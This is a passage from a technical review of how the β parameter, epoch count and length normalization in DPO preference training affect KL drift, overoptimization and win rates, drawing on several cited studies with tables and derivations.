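Rafailov and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find that the formula fits DPO, IPO and SLiC well. Its root-mean-square error was half that of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling, fit about as well as the formula. So there is good evidence that win rate rises and then falls as the square root of KL increases, but much less evidence for the logarithm in the formula.

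They also included intermediate checkpoints when fitting the curve, which puts early checkpoints of runs with small β on the same curve as final checkpoints of runs with larger β. If the two have the same quality at the same KL, choosing a larger β has the same result as stopping earlier, as Gao and colleagues found for the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. A good fit is consistent with this, but comparing checkpoints from different runs at matched KL would test it more directly.

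### Why the training metrics don't reveal the peak

In these experiments, the loss on held-out pairs did not reliably identify the best β or checkpoint. Rafailov and colleagues compared win rate with this loss and with implicit-reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. Accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate for DPO and SLiC. For IPO the correlation was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Within each model size there was no visible relationship. The results for the loss were similar, whereas in pre-training and instruction tuning a lower loss usually means a better model.

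This can happen because the loss and the accuracy depend only on recorded responses, while GPT-4 judges new ones that the policy writes. The loss also isn't comparable across values of β. A loss of 0.31 corresponds to βΔ = 1, which is a margin Δ of 2 nats at β = 0.5 and 100 nats at β = 0.01.

In an appendix, Rafailov and colleagues offer a reason why small values of β might do particular harm. It treats the choice of each token as a separate decision and interprets the model's logits as estimates of the reward to come. The estimated value of a partly written response is

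V = β · log Σ π_ref(token) · exp(q(token)/β)

where q is the estimated reward from choosing that token and the sum covers all possible next tokens. With a large β, V is close to the average of q under the reference policy. With a small β, it is close to the highest q among the tokens, even if that estimate is wrong.

For example, suppose the reference gives two tokens equal probability. Both have a true value of 0, but the model estimates them at +1 and −1. A simple average would cancel the errors, but V is 0.43 at β = 1, 0.66 at β = 0.5 and 0.93 at β = 0.1. This overestimate then raises the value of every earlier token that leads there. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains only on recorded data, has a well-known problem of the same kind. Here, though, this is an interpretation of the results, and the sweep can't separate it from other explanations.

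Win rates did rise and then fall with one quantity in the usual logs. Rafailov and colleagues plotted them against the square root of an approximate forward KL, estimated from the preferred responses in held-out pairs, and the pattern was close to the one for reverse KL. A falling probability for the preferred responses is therefore not a sign of failure by itself. Rafailov and colleagues even call the decrease necessary for improvement, which is almost true by definition if the approximation holds, because any policy other than the reference has a positive forward KL. The useful finding is that too large a decrease goes with worse summaries. Choosing a checkpoint this way would still require win rates to determine how large is too large.

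### The role of length

Longer answers are one possible cause of overoptimization. Park and colleagues had shown that DPO responses grow longer throughout training, while their true win rate eventually stops improving. Rafailov and colleagues therefore trained the 2.8B model with and without Park and colleagues' length correction in the objective.

Both versions overoptimized, so length can't fully explain the problem. The corrected model had higher win rates after adjustment for length, but it did worse than the standard one when KL was low. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the correction changes the trade-off between KL and win rate but doesn't remove overoptimization, and might even worsen it.

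They also measured how closely drift follows length. For each model and checkpoint, they sampled summaries for held-out prompts and fitted

log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = γ · (length of y) + error

The average of the left-hand side over these samples is the reverse KL, so the regression measures how much of the variation in drift between responses comes from their length. Length explained much more of this variation for the 1B model than for the larger ones, and more when the KL budget was small. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies more heavily on simple features such as length.

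At least part of the correlation could arise because the drift is spread evenly over tokens. A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so a policy that had moved by the same amount on every token would have larger log-ratios on longer summaries, even if it had learned nothing about length. This doesn't affect the result with the length correction, which is a better test of whether length causes the decline.

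### How the best amount of drift depends on the data

All the runs used the same 92,000 pairs, so they can't show whether the peak would move with more data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) addresses this question for a policy that uses M comparisons and whose KL divergence from its reference is at most K nats.

In their model, every response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy's choice among relevant responses does not depend on their rewards. This setup places two limits on the average gain over the reference.

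The first comes from KL. For any positive number t, a policy within K nats of the reference can gain at most K/t + t · s²/2. Minimizing this bound over t gives s · √(2K), so even with perfect knowledge of the rewards, the gain would grow no faster than the square root of KL.

The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, and choosing one gives an average gain of zero. So the total gain cannot exceed the expected maximum of about 2pM normal variables, which is at most s · √(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

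Together these give

gain ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues also construct policies whose gain comes within a constant factor of this limit, with or without label noise. They recommend that K grow like log(pM). A smaller K wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

The recommended KL grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. With M = 92,000, the two limits meet at 12.1 nats if p = 1, the most generous assumption, and at 7.5 nats if p = 0.01. Ten times as many comparisons would add only about 2.3 nats in either case. Song and colleagues' DPO models drifted by about 45 nats or more, far beyond these values. But the theory assumes that the policy uses its KL efficiently, while real training also changes wording and style in ways that increase KL without affecting reward, so the slow growth is probably a better guide than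 the absolute numbers.

The bound also explains a plateau in reward better than a rise and fall. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), the bound stays constant, so extra drift doesn't help, but the bound doesn't imply that the reward falls. The proxy reward in their construction is each response's expected gold reward given the data, so a policy that optimizes it exactly never loses gold reward on average by moving further. The decline must have another cause, such as errors in a trained reward model or, in DPO, probability that moves to responses outside the data.

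Aouad and colleagues used a 70B reward model as the source of gold rewards. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then optimized against each small model by best-of-n sampling and, separately, by reweighting sampled responses with the formula for the RLHF optimum. At the best amount of optimization, the gold reward grew with the number of comparisons, M, roughly as a constant plus a multiple of √log M. For the 0.6B model with noiseless labels and best-of-n sampling, this fit explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

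However, a plain log M explained 99.0% and fit slightly better for the same model with noisy labels. The two functions are almost linearly related over this range, so they are hard to tell apart, although paired tests favoured √log M for the two larger models. These fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs, so they support the recommendation for K only indirectly.

The experiments also didn't involve DPO or any other policy training. Each prompt had 8,192 sampled responses, which limits the KL to about 8 nats for best-of-n sampling and 9 for reweighting. Aouad and colleagues list policy training and human preferences as future work. With DPO, a larger dataset would also mean more steps per epoch. In Rafailov and colleagues' runs, KL rose with almost every additional step, so adding data at a fixed β and learning rate could increase drift much faster than log M.

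## β and the number of epochs varied together

In the runs on Reddit summaries, KL was still rising when the single epoch ended. A β that works for one epoch could therefore be too small for four, and a larger β might make the longer run safe. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) trained models at two values of β for one, two and four epochs to compare DPO with their own method, χPO. Their results also show how much damage a small β and long training do, separately and together.

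### Win rates by β and epochs

The reference policy was a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model already fine-tuned on summaries, and the training data were about 93,000 pairs from TL;DR. With 64 pairs per step, an epoch took about 1,450 steps. GPT-4o compared each trained model's summaries of 512 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. The table gives the average win rate of the final checkpoints over three random seeds, with standard errors.

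| β | Epochs | DPO win rate, % | χPO win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 56.1 ± 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 48.0 ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 50.6 ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 52.8 ± 2.3 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 51.6 ± 0.8 |

Huang and colleagues consider β = 0.05 with one epoch a standard setup for DPO. Starting from that setup, cutting β to 0.005 lowers DPO's win rate by 41.1 points, and training for four epochs lowers it by 17.8. Doing both lowers it by 55.3 points. If we average over the two possible orders of these changes, the smaller β accounts for 39.3 of those points and the extra epochs for 16.0.

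This split depends on how large the changes were, since β fell by a factor of ten while the number of epochs rose only by a factor of four. On average, the model lost about 12 points for each halving of β and 8 for each doubling of the epochs, a much smaller difference. The losses were uneven, though, and at β = 0.05 the model lost 5.5 points in the second epoch and 12.3 over the next two.

The larger β protected the model against long training, though not enough to make four epochs harmless. Between one epoch and four, the odds of winning fell from 1.26 to 0.61 at β = 0.05, roughly by half, and from 0.17 to 0.005 at β = 0.005, by a factor of about 34. The second factor is rough, because a win rate of 0.5% is only two or three wins in 512 comparisons, but the difference between the two values of β is very large. Odds are a better measure here than percentage points. The win rate fell by 17.8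 points at β = 0.05 and by only 14.2 at β = 0.005, but the model with the smaller β won just 14.7% of comparisons after one epoch, so its win rate couldn't have fallen much further.

We can't tell from this experiment whether an even larger β would have been enough. The larger β in the experiment is half of TRL's default and a tenth of the 0.5 that Rafailov and colleagues used for Reddit summaries in 2023. A DPO run with β = 0.5 and four epochs would have been a better test of whether β can make up for long training.

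Extra epochs also change two things at once, because they add training steps and show the model the same pairs again. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because in two-epoch runs that Huang and colleagues evaluated every 250 steps, DPO peaked at about half an epoch, before it had seen any pair twice. In some of Rafailov and colleagues' runs, it peaked even earlier.

### What χPO changes

Training changes a response's probability by a factor of z = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). DPO's loss uses log z, and χPO replaces it with z + log z. The added term hardly matters for a response that has lost probability, because z is then close to zero. For a response that has gained a lot, z is far larger than log z.

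Suppose β = 0.05, the rejected response has kept its original probability, and fitting the labels requires a difference of 1 between the two implicit rewards. Let z be the preferred response's new probability divided by its original probability. DPO requires log z = 20, which makes the preferred response about 485 million times as likely as before. χPO requires z + log z = 21, which makes it about 18 times as likely.

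In the RLHF objective, this change amounts to adding a χ² divergence penalty to the KL penalty. The KL is the average of log z over the policy's responses, while the χ² divergence is, up to constants, the average of z. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under the KL penalty alone can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β). With both penalties, the limit is about 1 + R/β.

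The limit is most useful when the estimated reward is wrong. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the reference model gives 50% of its probability to a safe response with a reward of 0.5 and 40% to a worthless one. Two rare responses get 5% each, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The preference data contain neither rare response, and the trained model happens to swap their rewards. At β = 0.1, the DPO optimum puts 94% of the probability on the worthless rare response, while the χPO optimum puts 26% there and keeps 72% on the safe one.

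A larger β would reduce DPO's mistake, but it would also stop the policy from moving towards the safe response. In a more elaborate example, Huang and colleagues prove that no β avoids this conflict. For any β, DPO's shortfall against the safe choice shrinks no faster than 1/log n as the number of comparisons n grows. With a well-chosen β, χPO's shortfall can shrink like 1/√n. These guarantees assume a limit on how far implicit rewards can differ between any two responses. Without such a limit, χPO leaves C's probability undetermined in the three-response problem, just as DPO does.

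χPO's best win rate, 56.5%, is practically the same as DPO's best, 55.8%. Its advantage is that it better tolerates a small β or long training, though it still lost 8.5 points between one and four epochs at β = 0.05. Huang and colleagues describe it as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but their two values differ by only one order of magnitude.

χPO also had more tuning. For numerical stability, the training code used z^α + γ · log z, and Huang and colleagues searched over two values of α and two of γ at a fixed β. DPO had no comparable extra parameters. Five of the six settings apparently ended up with α = 1/4, which penalizes large ratios much less than the method in the theory. In the example with β = 0.05, the preferred response's probability would grow by a factor of about 16,000 with α = 1/4 and γ = 1, instead of 18. Choosing the best of four variants could easily produce a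 difference of 0.7 points, but not the gaps of 36 to 51 points at β = 0.005.

At the same β, χPO also stayed much closer to the reference in KL than DPO did. DPO with a larger β would have drifted less too, so part of χPO's advantage may come from stronger regularization. A comparison at equal KL would show how much of the advantage remains.

### β sweeps on chat models

Results on chat models point towards smaller values of β. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) applied DPO to three supervised fine-tuned models, using 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written answers scored by GPT-4. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges a model's answers to 804 instructions against GPT-4's own. The scores are win rates in percent, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

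| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B | Qwen2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 4.82 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 4.75 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 5.00 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 5.89 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 4.91 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate | 5.52 |
| 0.001 | – | – | degenerate |

Mistral did best at β = 0.01, and Tulu 2 and Qwen2 did best at 0.02, all well below the usual 0.1. Going below the best value can quickly make a model worse. At 0.01, half its best β, Tulu 2 was already worse than its starting point, and at 0.005 it stopped producing usable answers. The exact positions of the peaks are uncertain. If scores are treated as simple counts of wins, a score near 10% on 804 prompts has a standard error of about one percentage point, so Mistral's results at 0.01 and 0.02 are indistinguishable and Qwen2's peak could be chance.

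The sweep doesn't test the number of epochs. Each run lasted up to three epochs, but Liu and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500 steps and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. The checkpoints kept for different values of β may therefore come from different points in training. This may partly explain why Mistral at β = 0.005 still scored well above its starting point, while the Pythia model at the same β won only 14.7% of its comparisons after one epoch. The two results also came from different models, data and judging.

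However, two models allow a rough comparison of training lengths at β = 0.1. The developers of Zephyr had trained the same Mistral model on the same data for three epochs and kept the final checkpoint, because they found that overfitting didn't hurt its performance. That checkpoint scored 13.42, and the one Liu and colleagues selected scored 14.03. For Tulu 2, the developers' own DPO model scored 9.20 and the selected checkpoint scored 9.38. Both differences are within the noise, so three epochs at β = 0.1 don't seem to have harmed 7B chat models much. This is the best evidence here that a larger β can make longer training safe, although it comes from separate teams' runs and only one value of β.

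### What changed inside the chat models

Liu and colleagues also measured how often each model gives the preferred response in a held-out pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This is a stricter test than implicit-reward accuracy, which only measures whether the preferred response gained on the rejected one relative to the reference model. Mistral ranked 43.5% of pairs correctly before DPO, 49.5% after DPO at β = 0.1, 60.5% at 0.01 and 70.4% at 0.005. A small β is needed to reverse the reference model's ranking in many pairs, as the theory in the three-response section suggests. But ranking accuracy does not detect collapse. Tulu 2 reached its highest accuracy, 68.0%, at β = 0.005, where its answers had degenerated.

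Comparing individual tokens was more informative. For each token in Mistral's vocabulary, Liu and colleagues averaged across the held-out responses the difference between its log-probability under the trained model and the reference. Most tokens became less likely. A small group changed far more than the rest, and this group grew as β fell.

Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the one that marks the end of an answer lost the most probability, and it lost more at smaller β. As a result, models trained with a smaller β generally wrote longer answers. Mistral's average answer length rose from 205 before DPO to 359 after DPO with β = 0.01.

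Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL constraint on whole responses doesn't prevent extreme changes to single tokens. That is plausible, because one extreme token has little effect on the average over a long response. But they measured these changes only on responses in the dataset, not on the policy's own responses.

The best β also depended heavily on the reference model. When Liu and colleagues trained the same Mistral model with a stronger reference, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, it scored highest, 20.25, at β = 1. That is a hundred times the best β when the reference was its own starting model. With the same stronger reference, Tulu 2 scored below its starting score at β = 1 and degenerated at β = 0.1. In these runs the policy and the reference differ before training begins, so a large log-ratio doesn't necessarily mean that training has moved the policy far.

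### Settings in recent recipes

Recent recipes mostly use one or two epochs, fewer than TRL's default of three. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) gives its developers' recipe as β = 0.1, one epoch and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The developers also restrained the models with a second loss, weighted by 0.2, that raises the probability of the preferred response, and they considered it crucial for performance. They excluded the tokens that end an answer from the DPO loss because both responses contain them, so the loss would otherwise push their probability up and down at the same time. This may also prevent some of the damage that Liu and colleagues found at the ends of answers, though the report includes no test of this.

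Research papers use similar settings:

- *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses β = 0.1 for two epochs, with the same learning rate as TeleChat.
- *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) takes 0.1 from the original DPO work as the standard default. Its preferred and rejected responses are very similar in meaning, and the paper argues that a larger β would restrict changes of style too much.
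- *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trains models on several kinds of preference in succession, with β = 0.3 and one epoch for each. Its learning rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times TeleChat's, so the larger β doesn't necessarily mean less drift.
- *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) varies β and the learning rate but trains every configuration in its main grids for one epoch.

The β values look very different when the loss is normalized for length. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) uses β = 5 for one epoch, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same β for the open model OLMo 2 7B on its official preference data. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) also trains for one epoch and tries several values of β. It credits the Tülu 3 team with the advice that length normalization generally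 works better.

A length-normalized loss divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, |y|, so the quantity inside the sigmoid becomes

β · (log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] / |y_w| − log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] / |y_l|)

If both responses have L tokens, this is (β/L) · Δ. A normalized β of 5 gives the same loss as an ordinary β of 5/L, which is 0.1 for 50 tokens, 0.05 for 100 and 0.01 for 500. So a normalized β of 5 restrains drift less than the usual 0.1 for any answer longer than 50 tokens. For answers of 250 to 500 tokens, it corresponds to ordinary values between 0.02 and 0.01, the range where Liu and colleagues' two 7B models did best. Keeping β at 0.1 after normalizing would be equivalent to using 0.0002 in the ordinary loss for 500-token answers.

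When the lengths differ, no single conversion works. Suppose a preferred response has 100 tokens and a rejected one has 400, and training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.05 nats. The totals fall by 5 and 20 nats, so the ordinary margin is 15. At β = 0.1, that margin would correspond to an 82% probability that the preferred response is better, even though every token's log-probability fell by the same amount. The normalized margin is zero. Normalization therefore removes one way for a policy to reduce the loss through length alone, whatever the value of β.

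### Further training after DPO

Some developers follow DPO with an online stage of reinforcement learning against a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a larger β in the offline DPO stage leads to more reward hacking in the online stage, meaning that the policy raises its reward without a matching improvement at the task. One might expect the reverse, because a larger β should keep the policy near text that the reward model can score accurately.

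They trained Qwen3 14B on UltraFeedback with DPO at β = 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. To get these values, they measured the gap between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses in each pair, took the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles, and divided each by the median, which makes the middle value 1. Even the smallest is three times TRL's default, so the experiment doesn't cover the range most practitioners use.

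Sahoo and colleagues then trained each model further on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward was the average score from three small reward models, and the true measure was accuracy, the share of correct answers. They divided the reward and the accuracy by the size of their starting values, then subtracted the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward to get what they call the Goodhart gap. They measured damage as the area under this gap where it is positive, which was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 in order of increasing β.

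The design doesn't show that tighter offline training caused the difference. The online stage has its own penalty for moving away from the DPO model, with a coefficient proportional to the same β, so the three runs differed in both stages. Sahoo and colleagues also report no KL for the models after DPO, so we don't know how much closer a larger β kept them to the reference. A better test would use the same online penalty for all three models.

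There are also only three runs. The paper reports a perfect rank correlation between β and damage, with p below 0.05, but three unrelated numbers come out in increasing order one time in six, so an exact test on three runs cannot give a p-value that low. Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated seeds, even though they propose a protocol with at least three seeds.

The damage scores also leave out most of what happened during training, because the area ignores negative values and the gap was negative most of the time. By definition, a negative gap means that normalized accuracy was ahead of normalized reward, but the paper interprets it the wrong way round, as the reward overestimating performance. In the run with the smallest β, the gap fell to about −3 million. Division by a starting accuracy of zero would explain a number that large. The denominator would then be only the tiny constant that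 prevents an error, about 10⁻⁷, and a later accuracy of 36% would become roughly 3 million.

The proposed mechanism has little support either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a large β reduces the policy's entropy, so its answers vary less and the online stage can more easily push them toward ones the reward models misjudge. But entropy after DPO was almost the same in all three models, at 0.81 to 0.82, and it rose slightly during online training in the model with the largest β. In their appendix proof, they conclude that entropy rises with β. Disagreement among the reward models did increase with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, as they predicted. But the model with the largest β also gave the answers closest to the reward models' training data, which is what we would expect from the original argument for a large β.

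Sahoo and colleagues recommend keeping β below about 1.08, a threshold they got by fitting a three-parameter curve to the three damage scores. Such a curve can pass exactly through all three points, and they acknowledge that the perfect fit is not evidence that the curve has the right shape.

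## A sweep in which drift first rises and then falls with β

In the sweeps so far, a smaller β generally went with more drift or more damage. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, reports runs in which this relation reverses when β is very small. Drift was largest at a β of about 0.003 and fell on both sides. The relation reverses because β multiplies the gradient of the loss as well as the margin inside it, so a smaller β also makes the training steps smaller.

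### The sweep

Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a chat model with 4 billion parameters, on about 36,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Each run lasted six epochs with 24 pairs per step and a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The optimizer was plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam and its relatives, the usual optimizers for language models, rescale the gradient first, so the choice of SGD matters a great deal.

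Kruzhilov measured drift by sampling eight answers from the trained policy for each of 256 held-out prompts. He calls the result forward KL, but it is reverse KL. The table shows the average drift across runs at the epoch with the best pair loss, which is the DPO loss with β fixed at 1 and no reference model.

| β | Runs | KL per token, nats | Mean margin on held-out pairs, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
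| 0.0005 | 4 | 0.042 | 16.2 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 0.353 | 28.1 |
| 0.0015 | 3 | 0.611 | 73.3 |
| 0.002 | 4 | 0.833 | 122 |
| 0.0025 | 5 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.003 | 4 | 0.994 | 152 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 0.842 | 120 |
| 0.0075 | 2 | 0.659 | 90.6 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.540 | 75.1 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.290 | 45.4 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.130 | 29.4 |
| 0.075 | 2 | 0.066 | 21.9 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.019 | 14.9 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.010 | 12.3 |

The peak is far too large to be noise. KL was 0.83 at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, while repeated runs at the same β had a standard deviation of at most 0.05. The paper reports five seeds for each of the four β values in its main graph, but the appendix lists four seeds. A KL of 1 nat per token is also a lot of drift, since it means the trained model gives a typical token of its own text about 2.7 times the probability the original model does.

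To the right of the peak, the usual relation between β and drift holds closely. Raising β tenfold, from 0.0075 to 0.075, reduced KL tenfold. To the left of the peak, however, cutting β from 0.002 to 0.0005 reduced KL by a factor of 20. The run with the smallest β therefore ended about as close to the reference model as one would expect with TRL's default of 0.1, which is 200 times larger.

We can't tell from the sweep which β gives the best answers, because it has no win rates for most of these settings. The pair loss was lowest at β = 0.0025 and 0.003, where drift was greatest, but that loss is computed only on recorded responses. The paper is a single-author preprint, and all its models have 4 billion parameters or fewer and use LoRA. I expect the general shape of the curve to carry over to full fine-tuning with SGD, but not the specific values.

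### Why a very small β keeps the model near its start

As in the runs on Reddit summaries, the gradient for a pair is proportional to β · σ(−βΔ). RMSProp largely cancelled the leading β in those runs, but SGD does not, so β scales the whole step and also determines how soon the steps shrink.

These two effects work in opposite directions. At the start, Δ is 0 and the product is β/2, which is 0.05 for β = 0.1 and 0.005 for β = 0.01, so the larger β gives steps ten times as large. By the time the margin reaches 50 nats, the product has fallen to 0.0007 for β = 0.1 but only to 0.0038 for β = 0.01, and the larger β gives steps less than a fifth as large.

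Kruzhilov checked the effect at the start of training directly and found that the average size of the first logged gradient was proportional to β, to within about 2%, across a twentyfold range.

Kruzhilov says that earlier work had not isolated this effect on step size. That seems too strong, since He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had already split the gradient into the same two factors in *SP^2DPO*, calling them scale and saturation. Kruzhilov adds a measurement of the consequences for drift and a simple model of them.

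The model assumes that training on a pair effectively stops once β · σ(−βΔ) falls to some tolerance τ. Since σ(−βΔ) equals 1/(1 + e^(βΔ)), this happens when 1 + e^(βΔ) = β/τ. Solving for the margin gives

Δ_stop = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

The product starts at β/2 and only gets smaller as the margin grows. If β is at most 2τ, the product is at or below the tolerance τ from the first step, and the model never moves from its starting point. Kruzhilov calls this range of β the dead zone.

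As β increases past 2τ, the stopping margin rises and then falls. With v = β/τ − 1, the derivative of Δ_stop with respect to β is zero when log v = 1 + 1/v, which has one solution, v ≈ 3.59. The peak is therefore at β = (1 + v) · τ, or about 4.6τ, where the margin is about 0.28/τ and β · Δ is about 1.28.

In the sweep, drift peaked somewhere between β = 0.0025 and 0.003, which implies a τ of about 0.0006. With that value, the dead zone ends at β = 0.0012, and the formula gives these margins:

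| β | Predicted stopping margin, nats | Measured mean margin, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 (dead zone) | 28.1 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75.1 |
| 0.1 | 51 | not measured |

(At β = 0.001 the formula itself gives −405. A negative value just means that the step size starts below the tolerance.)

The predicted margins at β = 0.002 and 0.01 are about 3.5 times too large. This isn't a serious problem, because the formula describes a single pair trained as far as it will go, while the measurements average over held-out pairs. How the margin changes with β is a better test of the formula. From β = 0.0015 to 0.075, the measured margin stays between 26% and 34% of the prediction, even though β increases 50-fold. At β = 0.2 and 0.3, it rises to more than half of the prediction, so the predicted margin shrinks too quickly at large β.

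This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because τ was estimated from the same sweep. Kruzhilov also estimated τ from the shape of the whole margin curve and got 0.00064, but describes the match as an internal consistency check. An independent test would require fixing τ before looking at the runs.

### Is the dead zone really dead?

The formula does worst at very small β. At β = 0.001, inside the dead zone, it predicts that the model stays at the reference, but the measured KL reached 0.35 nats per token. Kruzhilov suggests that random variation between batches can move the model even there, and says that τ combines the effects of this noise, learning-rate decay and the limited number of steps.

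A simpler explanation is that these runs had not finished. The paper's appendix has an equation for how the margin grows when every pair behaves alike and each step's effect on the margin stays constant apart from the factor β · σ(−βΔ) and the learning rate:

Δ + (e^(βΔ) − 1)/β = β · G

G measures the total amount of training. It is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, multiplied by the squared length of the margin's gradient with respect to the parameters. For this sweep, the appendix's estimates give a G of about 57,000.

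When βΔ is small, the left side is close to 2Δ, so the margin is about β · G/2. That is 14 nats at β = 0.0005 and 28 nats at β = 0.001, close to the measured 16.2 and 28.1. In this range, the model moves at a rate proportional to β, and the number of training steps limits how far it moves, rather than any tolerance for drift.

The same equation produces a peak, because at large β the e^(βΔ) term dominates and the margin shrinks again. But the predicted peak is near β = 0.012, about four times too high, so the equation can't fully explain the sweep either. It leaves out the growth of the margin's gradient during training, and the close match at the two smallest values of β may be partly luck.

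The two explanations differ in how the β at the peak should vary with the learning rate. It should be inversely proportional to the learning rate if training stops at a fixed noise floor, and to the square root of the learning rate if training runs out of steps. Kruzhilov ran a second HelpSteer3 experiment at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, but its three values of β, spread from 0.00005 to 0.1, are too far apart to locate a peak. Under either explanation, the peak's position depends on the training setup, so 0.003 has no special significance for DPO.

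The dead zone also depends on the form of the loss. The original IPO loss is (Δ − 1/(2β))², and its derivative with respect to Δ is −1/β at the start of training, so with SGD a smaller β would make the first steps larger.

### Why Adam hides the effect

Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the root mean square of its recent values, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. Write the gradient as β · h, where h is everything except the factor β in front. The update is then proportional to

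β · mean(h) / (β · rms(h) + ε) = mean(h) / (rms(h) + ε/β)

If β is large enough, ε/β is negligible and the factor of β in front cancels. The update falls to half its normal size when β equals ε/rms(h). Well below that value, the update is proportional to β, as with SGD.

With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the threshold is tiny. Kruzhilov estimated from training logs that it started at 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3 4B on UltraFeedback and at 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for Mamba-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on Anthropic-HH. Both thresholds fell as the gradients grew. Even with the higher threshold, ε makes the update at β = 0.01 only about 0.1% smaller.

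For β between 0.01 and 0.2, Adam removes the effect of β on the step size but not its effect on saturation. A smaller β lets margins grow further before the updates fade, so the model drifts more. RMSProp does the same in Rafailov and colleagues' sweep, so their results are compatible with Kruzhilov's. Even with SGD, KL fell steadily as β rose from 0.01 to 0.3, because those values are above the β at which drift peaks.

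The cancellation breaks down if β is small enough. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3 4B on UltraFeedback with AdamW, a common version of Adam, at β = 10⁻⁸, 7 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. At the three smallest values, the KL stayed close to zero and the loss hardly moved from its starting value of log 2. At 10⁻³ the model clearly learned, although the same β was inside the dead zone in the SGD sweep.

With Adam's default settings, the dead zone rarely matters in practice, because few people would choose a β of 10⁻⁶. It could matter with a larger ε, because the threshold is proportional to ε. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the initial thresholds above would become 0.0007 and 0.011, and the second is within the range people use.

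### Equal losses, unequal drift

The DPO loss depends only on β · Δ, so models trained with different β can have the same loss but different margins. Kruzhilov shows how much this matters in practice by training pairs of models with SGD and setting the learning rate inversely proportional to β. The table gives the results after six epochs.

| Training data and model | β | Learning rate | Validation loss | KL per token, nats |
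|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3 4B | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻³ | 0.5210 | 0.814 |
| | 0.02 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5219 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral 3B | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6624 | 0.721 |
| | 0.03 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6591 | 0.116 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3 4B | 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5826 | 0.085 |
| | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5847 | 0.008 |
| Anthropic-HH, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.005 | 3 × 10⁻³ | 0.6607 | 4.056 |
| | 0.015 | 1 × 10⁻³ | 0.6593 | 1.325 |

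In the first comparison, which averages four seeds, the two losses differ by less than 0.001, but one model drifted almost three times as far as the other. The model with β = 0.02 also had a higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, 62.4% compared with 48.6% for the model with β = 0.01. The judge was Qwen2.5 14B rather than GPT-4, so these scores aren't comparable with those that Liu and colleagues reported. We also have no score for the model before DPO, so we don't know whether the run with more drift improved it.

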